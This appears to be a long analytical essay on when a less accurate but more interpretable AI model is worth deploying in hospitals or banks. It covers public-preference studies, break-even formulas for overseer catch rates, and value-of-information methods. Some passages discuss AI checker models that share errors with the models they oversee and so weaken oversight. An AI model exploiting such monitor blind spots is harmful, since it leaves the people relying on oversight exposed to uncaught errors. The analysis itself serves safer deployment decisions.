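*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies in which 2,475 people rated how important it was to be able to understand AI systems in a range of uses. Participants wanted understandable systems at every level of accuracy, and considered this more important when a decision had high stakes or distributed something scarce. When they had to choose between understanding a system and accuracy, they gave priority to accuracy, including when stakes were high or resources were scarce.

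Asking people only whether explanations matter can mislead a hospital, because those who say yes most firmly may also be the most willing to give up explanations.

Quick survey answers may also change when people have time to think. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), van der Veer, Riste and colleagues report on two citizens' juries in the United Kingdom, each with 18 members of the public who met for five days and then voted. The jurors compared a system that was right 75% of the time and fully explained its decisions, one that was right 85% of the time and partly explained them, and one that was right 95% of the time and gave no explanation.

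The jurors voted on four uses. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explanation at least as much as accuracy for selecting job applicants and for a decision in criminal justice. They reasoned that a rejected applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, and that people can find and correct bias more easily in a system that provides explanations. In medicine, they gave more weight to the consequences of a wrong decision.

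Thirty-six people cannot represent a country, although they understood the question better than most survey participants do. The more serious limitation is that the juries did not vote on a small accuracy gap. The jurors gained 20 percentage points of accuracy by giving up the full explanation, but in Krishnamoorthy's comparison on tables of data, the readable model was only 0.44 points less accurate than the best boosted trees. Someone who would not give up 20 points for an explanation might give up half a point.

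A Danish survey seems to contradict the juries. In a choice experiment reported in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ploug, Sundby and colleagues asked 1,027 adults to choose repeatedly between hypothetical hospital systems that differed in six features. They then inferred the weight of each feature from the choices. A doctor's responsibility for the final decision received 46.8% of the total weight, explainability 27.3% and testing for discrimination 14.8%. Accuracy and two other features made up the remaining 11.1%.

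These percentages do not mean that Danes would accept a much less accurate system in return for an explanation. Researchers usually calculate them as

weight of a feature = value of its best level − value of its worst level, divided by the sum of these differences for all features

The weight given to accuracy depends on the range of accuracy levels the study offered. Suppose a patient values an explanation at 1 and each percentage point of accuracy at 0.1, and the systems differ only in these two features. If they differ by 5 points in accuracy, accuracy gets 0.5 / 1.5, or 33% of the weight. If they differ by 20 points, it gets 2 / 3, or 67%. The patient's preferences haven't changed, and an explanation is still worth 10 points of accuracy. A hospital needs to know that exchange rate, which a list of weights does not give.

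The Danish results are more informative about what people want besides accuracy. The most important feature was a doctor who takes responsibility, which a hospital can provide with either kind of model.

Other choice experiments measure how much people would pay for an explanation. König, Wurster and Siewert (2022), in *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*, surveyed more than 1,000 people in Germany about personal AI assistants. Participants valued explanations, but small extra costs cancelled out that value. The result is better evidence about consumer purchases than about medical care, because a phone assistant has little in common with a cancer diagnosis.

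### How far these preferences should guide a hospital or bank

Participants in all of these studies have to accept the accuracy figures they are given for each system. A juror choosing between the pneumonia models would have seen that the neural network scored better, but would not have learned about the asthma problem. Participants who favor accuracy therefore want accuracy that holds up in use, and their preference does not establish which model has it.

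People may also want explanations because of a mistaken belief. If patients want them because they expect explanations to help doctors catch more errors, the evidence on overseers gives that expectation little support, and a hospital that follows their preference could harm them. The hospital would do better to tell patients what the experiments found and ask again.

People may also want an explanation for reasons other than catching errors. Someone refused by a bank may want to know why so that they can object, improve their chances or feel that they have been treated with respect. Nobody can call this preference mistaken, and only the people affected can report how strong it is. A bank or hospital should count satisfying it as a benefit of explanation, separate from any errors the explanation prevents. It should count this benefit only once, since an opaque model with a good explanation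 may also provide it.

Stated preferences should therefore inform the choice but not decide it. They cannot override the legal minimums, because a majority that does not care about reasons has no authority to waive a rejected applicant's right to them. They also average over people who face different risks. A healthy juror risks nothing by voting for the more accurate kidney system, while a patient with a rare condition might need someone to be able to read the rule.

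Public bodies have the strongest reason to follow public preferences, because they act on the public's behalf and their users often cannot go elsewhere. A public body could put its own decision to a citizens' jury, telling jurors the accuracy gap it has measured and how sure it is of the figure. The jury should include people the system will affect, and their votes should be reported separately. A hospital can sometimes let each patient choose between models, provided that both are safe enough to use and someone explains what the patient would give up with each.

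## Calculating when the accuracy loss is worth accepting

A less accurate model can do less harm than a more accurate one if overseers catch enough of its extra errors. A short calculation gives the number they would have to catch, although several of its inputs are usually guesses.

### The break-even formula

An error that an overseer catches costs only the work of correcting it, while one that gets through does its full harm. Overseers also need time to review cases, and they sometimes question correct answers. The expected loss per case is therefore

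e × (1 − c) × H + e × c × K + (1 − e) × f × A + R

Here, e is the model's error rate, c is the catch rate, and H is the average harm of an error that gets through. K is the cost of correcting a caught error, f is the share of correct answers that the overseer wrongly flags, A is the cost of each false alarm, and R is the cost of reviewing a case.

If all the terms after the first are equal for the two models, the checkable model is better when

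checkable model's error rate / opaque model's error rate < opaque model's missed share / checkable model's missed share

The missed share, 1 − c, is the share of errors that get through. H cancels out, so a hospital can compare the models without putting a price on a death if their errors are equally bad on average. Otherwise, it should weight the errors first, as in a net benefit calculation.

These invented figures illustrate the formula. An opaque model errs in 4% of cases, and overseers catch 30% of its errors. A checkable model errs in 5% of cases, but overseers catch 50% of its errors because they can follow its reasoning.

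| Per 1,000 cases | Opaque model | Checkable model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 40 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 12 | 25 |
| Errors that get through | 28 | 25 |

The checkable model is better because the ratio of the error rates, 1.25, is less than the ratio of the missed shares, 1.4. It breaks even at a catch rate c of 44%, where 50 × (1 − c) = 28. If each error that gets through causes harm worth 10,000, preventing three per 1,000 cases is worth 30 per case, so the hospital could spend up to 30 more per case on reviewing the checkable model.

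If overseers caught 30% of either model's errors, they would miss 35 of the checkable model's errors and 28 of the opaque model's. Seeing the reasoning therefore has to raise the catch rate by 14 percentage points to make up for one point of accuracy. In the earlier experiments, it raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 28% to 48% on law school questions, which would be enough here, but the share stayed at 46% on science problems.

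A smaller accuracy gap is much easier to make up. In Krishnamoorthy's comparison, LightGBM was wrong in 12.15% of cases and the more readable explainable boosting machine in 12.59%. If overseers caught 30% of LightGBM's errors, they would need to catch only 32.4% of the explainable boosting machine's to end up with the same error rate.

### Corrections, false alarms and review time

The other terms can reverse the result. If correcting a caught error costs 200, the hospital spends 2.60 more per case on corrections with the checkable model, because it corrects 25 errors per 1,000 cases with that model and 12 with the opaque one.

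Suppose also that overseers wrongly flag 5% of the checkable model's correct answers. Per 1,000 cases, they would raise 47.5 false alarms and catch 25 real errors, so about two-thirds of their flags would be mistaken. With the opaque model, overseers see less to object to and flag 2% of correct answers, or 19.2 cases. If a second opinion on each flagged answer costs 100, the checkable model's 28.3 extra false alarms add 2.83 to the cost per case.

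The more serious danger is that overseers replace correct answers with wrong ones. If they do this in one false alarm out of ten, the checkable model's extra false alarms create 2.83 new errors per 1,000 cases, at a cost of 28.30 per case. Together these costs come to 33.73, more than the advantage of 30. A hospital that measures only how many errors its overseers catch would miss these costs and choose the wrong model.

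Reviewing every case may not be worthwhile with either model. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for this. Review pays only if

chance that the answer is correct < 1 − chance of an error after review − cost of review / harm of an error

If we ignore false alarms and corrections, reviewing answers in the example is worth up to 250 per case for the checkable model and 120 for the opaque one. The checkable model's figure is based on review preventing 25 errors per 1,000 cases. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that the cost of checking, more than the frequency of errors, determines whether a regulated firm gains from using AI. Checking a figure that a model has copied from a form is quick, but checking a judgement can take nearly as long as making it. Readable reasoning helps only if it makes checking faster or improves its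 result.

### The value of finding a fault before use

The break-even formula covers errors that overseers catch one case at a time. It leaves out the benefit of finding a systematic fault, such as the asthma rule, by reading the model before use. The expected value of such a review per year is

chance that a fault exists × chance that the review finds it × cases harmed per year × harm per case

Only faults that the test data cannot reveal belong here, because the measured error rate already includes the others. The second factor should be how much the model's readability raises the chance of finding the fault, since reviewers may also find faults in an opaque model by testing it.

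Suppose a hospital with 10,000 patients a year thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden fault that would harm 50 of them. Reviewers would find it in half of cases if they could read the model and in a tenth if they could not, a difference of 0.4. If the hospital values the harm at 10,000 per patient, readability is worth 0.2 × 0.4 × 50 × 10,000, or 40,000 a year. If overseers caught 30% of either model's errors, the checkable model's lower accuracy would cost 700,000 a year, which is more than readability is worth. But if the fault were deadly and the hospital valued the harm at 200,000 per patient, readability would be worth 800,000 a year and the checkable model would be the better choice.

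That conclusion depends on the 20%, which is a guess. If the chance were 10%, the review would be worth 400,000 and the opaque model would again be the better choice. A hospital could start from its own record of reviews, but a short record provides little evidence. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* gives the upper 95% confidence limit for something that has not happened in n independent trials as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If ten reviews of similar models had found no serious fault, the chance of finding one in the next review could still be as high as 26%.

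The chance that reviewers find an existing fault is also largely unknown. In a related test, described in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) trained one model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them, then asked a language model, standing in for a human reviewer, to tell which was which. Showing it the one or two most important internal features did not measurably change its accuracy. Showing it five raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points, although the top three already held nearly all the information an ideal reviewer would have needed. A rule about asthma is much easier to read than the internal features of a neural network, so people reading a transparent model may do better.

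### Why a measured catch rate can mislead

Organisations usually estimate a catch rate by planting errors, so that they know how many there are to find. The result depends on what they plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions of information from a paper. A hospital that planted only wrong statements would not learn how often its overseers notice a missing warning. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also found that detection generally rises as planted errors become more blatant, so a hospital could raise its measured catch rate just by planting more obvious mistakes.

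People also miss more errors when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of all the cases then had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The session differed from normal work in other ways too, but laboratory experiments show the same pattern. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

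Many experiments on overseers used a far higher share of wrong answers than a good model would give; Palod and colleagues made half of their answers wrong. Catch rates in normal work are therefore probably lower. If both catch rates in the worked example fell by 20 points, to 10% and 30%, the overseer would miss 36 of the opaque model's errors and 35 of the checkable model's. The checkable model's advantage would shrink from three errors to one, even though the gap between the catch rates stayed the same.

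A model with fewer errors may also get less scrutiny. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer. The reviewer was told that a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, so checking everything saved time only if the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, and switched close to that rate. Under those instructions, a reviewer might check nothing from a model that errs 4% of the time and everything from one that errs 5% of the time. The difference in catch rates would then come from the models' error rates, not from how readable their reasoning is.

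A hospital could mix known errors into routine work to keep overseers alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searching for rare letters on a screen found more of the real targets when the researchers planted extra ones. But the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones, so this method would do little for faults that nobody has thought of.

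### Overseers who fail on the same cases

The checkable model's extra errors may be unusually easy to catch. Suppose both models fail on the same 40 hard cases per 1,000, and overseers catch 12 of those errors, or 30%, with either model. The checkable model also fails on ten easy cases, and overseers catch nine of them because the answers are plainly absurd. Overseers then catch 21 of its 50 errors, or 42%, even though the readable reasoning didn't help them. They miss 29 of its errors, compared with 28 of the opaque model's. To learn what the reasoning adds, the hospital has to show overseers the same errors with and without it.

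When the overseer is another model, the two may share mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study pairs of models that judge the same claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and a better model accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both accept the same 0.5% of false claims. Checking by the weaker model would then expose 90% of the better model's errors. If the weaker model also makes every error the better one makes, both accept the same 5%, and checking would expose none of the better model's errors.

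In tests of 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues used one method of reading the models' internal activity and found average correlations of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. At the error rates above, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would raise the share of exposed errors from 43% to 56%. In their data, however, using a checker from another family barely reduced the number of false claims that both models accepted, because the models' own error rates mattered more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A hospital should therefore measure how many of its model's errors the checker misses rather than calculate it from their separate error rates.

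### Tired reviewers

Readable reasoning gives reviewers more to read, so they have to work faster unless the hospital hires more of them. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling radiologists' reading speed raises errors of omission by 25%. If the same increase applied to reviewers of the checkable model, the share of errors they miss would rise from 50% to 62.5%. About 31 errors per 1,000 would get through, and the opaque model would be better.

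Long shifts may have a similar effect. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites research in which radiologists' errors peaked 10 to 12 hours into a shift. But *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital where night reports needed no more correction than daytime ones. Radiologists there handled fewer reports per hour at night and had compulsory rest before and after the shift. A hospital can therefore protect its catch rate by limiting workload, but it must count the extra staff in the cost of review.

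### Changing populations and rare disasters

Error rates and catch rates are measured in a particular population, and if the patients change, both models may get worse by different amounts. Readability does not necessarily prevent this, and in the economic model of Blattner and colleagues it can make the problem worse. Suppose a second hospital has more elderly patients, but patients with the same recorded facts face the same risk as at the first hospital. A complex model that has learned the correct risk for every kind of patient will still be correct there, while a simple model, which is a compromise suited to the original mix of patients, may fit the new mix badly.

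This result assumes that the complex model had enough data on every kind of patient. It does not cover the pneumonia case, where sending asthma patients home would have changed their risk.

Rare disasters are a problem for any calculation based on averages. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* points out that a test needs about 2,995 independent cases with no critical errors to show, with 95% confidence, that the critical error rate is below 0.1%. Suppose each critical error causes a loss of 1,000,000. A model that passed this test could still have an expected loss of nearly 1,000 per case from critical errors, several times the loss from ordinary errors in the worked example. The hospital could not then justify choosing either model from the figures it had measured.

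It is better to set a limit on such errors than to include them in the average. The same work proposes that an organisation set a maximum rate for each critical error in advance, and reject any system whose upper confidence limit for that rate exceeds the maximum, however good its overall score. Cases from the same source may share a flaw, so 3,000 patients from one hospital may provide less evidence than 3,000 from many hospitals.

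### Using ranges

An organisation that does not know its catch rates can test whether plausible values would change the decision. The next table uses the error rates of 4% and 5% to show how many fewer errors per 1,000 cases get through with the checkable model. A negative number means more get through.

| Checkable model's catch rate | Opaque model's is 20% | Opaque model's is 30% | Opaque model's is 40% |
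|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −3 | −7 | −11 |
| 40% | +2 | −2 | −6 |
| 50% | +7 | +3 | −1 |
| 60% | +12 | +8 | +4 |

If the hospital is confident that the checkable model's catch rate is at least 60% and the opaque model's is at most 40%, it can choose the checkable model without further study. If it is confident only that both rates are between 30% and 50%, it can't decide from the table alone.

It also helps to separate noticing an error from correcting it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the American food assistance programme, varies the two separately. In its baseline, AI flags 80% of detectable errors and staff correct 80% of the real errors flagged. When either figure rises from 60% to 100%, the number of jurisdictions that reach the accuracy target through AI review alone increases from 17 to 21.

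In the hospital example, a catch rate of 50% could mean that overseers notice 62.5% of errors and correct 80% of those. If they corrected only 60%, the catch rate would fall to 37.5%, below the break-even point. Such a hospital might gain more from giving overseers the authority and time to act than from clearer reasoning. The hospital should also test low values for both rates together, because an overworked team may notice fewer errors and correct a smaller share of them.

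### When to buy more evidence

More evidence is worth collecting only if it could change the decision. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate the value of that evidence. The researchers tested a model that predicts death after a heart attack on 500 patients. At a threshold of 2%, its net benefit was 0.0692, compared with 0.0672 for treating everyone aggressively. They then drew 10,000 samples from the same 500 patients. The model had the higher net benefit in about 76% of the samples, and treating everyone had the higher net benefit in the rest.

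Using the model is the best choice on this evidence, but that choice may be wrong. Choosing the better option in each sample would raise net benefit by an average of 0.0005. This is the expected value of perfect information, the most that further testing could gain. Across the 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year, it is equivalent to correctly identifying 400 more patients who would otherwise die within 30 days. Another validation study would probably be worth its cost to a national body, though perhaps not to one small hospital.

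The same method works for catch rates. Suppose the checkable model's catch rate is equally likely to be 40%, 50% or 60%, while the opaque model's is known to be 30%. The checkable model would let through 30, 25 or 20 errors per 1,000 cases, compared with 28 for the opaque one. Its average of 25 is lower, so the hospital should choose it. But if the true rate is 40%, the opaque model would let through two fewer errors per 1,000 cases, which is worth 20 per case. The chance of that is one in three, so knowing the true rate before choosing is worth about 6.67 per case, or 200,000 a year for a hospital with 30,000 cases.

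If every plausible catch rate were above 44%, the information would be worth nothing, because the hospital would choose the checkable model anyway.

A real study is worth less than perfect information. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to a study of a given size. Estimating a catch rate requires a large study because only the cases the model gets wrong count. If overseers caught exactly half of the checkable model's errors, the hospital would need about 267 errors for the 95% confidence interval to stay above 44%. At an error rate of 5%, that means reviewing more than 5,300 cases. The opaque model's catch rate would need a separate study.

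### Formal theories of interpretability and explanation

*The Price of Interpretability*, by Dimitris Bertsimas and three colleagues, measures how much accuracy a model loses by being easier to explain. The researchers assume that a person learns a model one step at a time and that each step should make sense. In one example, a formula estimates a child's age from height and weight. Starting with the height term gives an average squared error of 1.13, and adding weight reduces the error to 0.25. Starting with the weight term gives an error of 4.74, because the formula lowers the estimated age as weight increases, which makes no sense without height. Both orders lead to the same formula, but the first is easier to follow.

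The researchers score each path by a weighted sum of the errors after every step, and give a model the score of its best path. With equal weights, the path that starts with height scores 1.38 and the other scores 4.99. They then look for the model m that minimises

prediction error of m + λ × interpretability score of m

Changing λ traces a curve that shows how much accuracy is lost for each gain in interpretability. In an example using California school test scores, the starting model used only the share of pupils who qualified for reduced-price lunches. Four small changes reduced its error from 0.122 to 0.097, close to the lowest possible value of 0.095.

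Whether a school authority should accept the accuracy loss shown on the curve depends on λ, and the theory has no term for errors that an overseer catches. The break-even formula has such a term, but it treats "checkable" as a yes-or-no property. An organisation could use both by taking several models from the curve and measuring how well overseers catch each model's errors.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman begin with the decision that an explanation is supposed to improve. In their analysis, an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal decision-maker who already has the model's prediction and all the facts about the case, because it is calculated from them and contains no new information. It can help only people who don't make full use of what they already have.

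This ideal decision-maker also knows exactly how the facts relate to the outcome, but no hospital knows this. The asthma rule was valuable because the team did not know what its data implied, so the theorem doesn't give a reason to skip reading a model before using it.

Guo and colleagues distinguish the most anyone could gain by using the facts perfectly, how much of that gain people miss in their own decisions, and how much an explanation improves those decisions. They applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to recognise fake hotel reviews, and highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. But highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, so the content of the explanation may have contributed little. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between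 −2 and +1 points. People were already using nearly all the useful information in those explanations when they made their own judgements.

A hospital could estimate the possible gain before buying a checkable model. Suppose the checkable model lets 35 errors per 1,000 through when overseers see no reasoning, and would let 30 through if they used the same facts perfectly. No explanation could then reduce the errors below 30, so the opaque model, which lets 28 through, would still be better.

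In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a similar measure to design explanations. They calculate how much a piece of information could improve on the decisions people already make, then highlight the inputs that contribute most to that improvement. In an online experiment, adding these highlights to a standard explanation reduced people's errors more than the standard explanation alone.

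*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that a model's value to a person depends on their combined information. If the opaque model's extra correct answers are all on cases that doctors already get right, its higher accuracy is worth little to them. Hospitals should therefore compare the final decisions doctors make when using each model, as well as the models' own error rates.

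Blattner and colleagues give an exact condition for when a regulator should allow a complex model with an explanation. The part of the regulator's disagreement with the lender that the explanation fails to reveal must be smaller than the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple model cannot reproduce. In their data on American credit cards, an unrestricted lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. A general explanation reduced this difference to 0.9 points, and one aimed at the disparity reduced it almost to zero. A very simple model reduced it by only 1 point and predicted default considerably worse.

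### Choosing what to deploy

A hospital should accept the lower accuracy if the checkable model gives better overall results at every plausible catch rate, even after accounting for false alarms and review time. The model must also meet the legal minimums and the hospital's limits on critical errors. When the accuracy gap is close to zero, a small chance of finding a hidden fault may justify choosing the checkable model.

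Sometimes it makes sense to use the checkable model for only some cases. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 cases are routine, and each model makes 16 errors on them. Overseers catch half of the checkable model's routine errors and 30% of the opaque model's. On the other 200 cases, the opaque model makes 24 errors and the checkable one makes 34, and overseers catch a fifth of either model's errors. Using the opaque model for every case leaves about 30 errors uncaught, and using the checkable one leaves about 35. Using the checkable model for routine cases and the opaque one for the rest leaves about 27.

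The hospital may do better to keep the accurate model and spend the money on other safeguards. In the original example, raising the opaque model's catch rate from 30% to 40% would reduce uncaught errors from 28 to 24, one fewer than with the checkable model. Getting ratings from other models or asking doctors to record their own judgement first might achieve this. The improvement is worth 40 per case, so the hospital could spend up to that much on it.

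The hospital may also be right to deploy neither model. Doctors working without a model might let only 20 errors per 1,000 through, fewer than with either model in the example. Or both models might exceed the limit on critical errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* warns against relaxing such a limit after seeing the test results. The hospital can instead keep testing the models on past cases, where their mistakes do not affect anyone's treatment.
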